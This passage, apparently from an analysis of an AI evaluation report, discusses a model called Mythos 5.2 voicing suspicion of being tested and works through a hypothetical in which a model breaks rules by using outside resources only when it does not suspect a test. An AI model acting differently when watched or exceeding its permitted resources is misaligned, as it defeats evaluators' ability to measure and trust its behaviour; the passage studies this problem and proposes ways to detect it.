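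The test may also have affected the result. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test may assign a smaller gain to breaking a rule. If a hypothetical model suspected a test in 92% of scenarios and never used outside resources in those, but used them in 39% of the rest, its overall rate would be 3.1%, even though its behavior when it suspected nothing hadn't improved. To rule this out, evaluators would have to compare violation rates in scenarios that the model finds equally realistic. To measure its temperature, they would also have to vary the gain.
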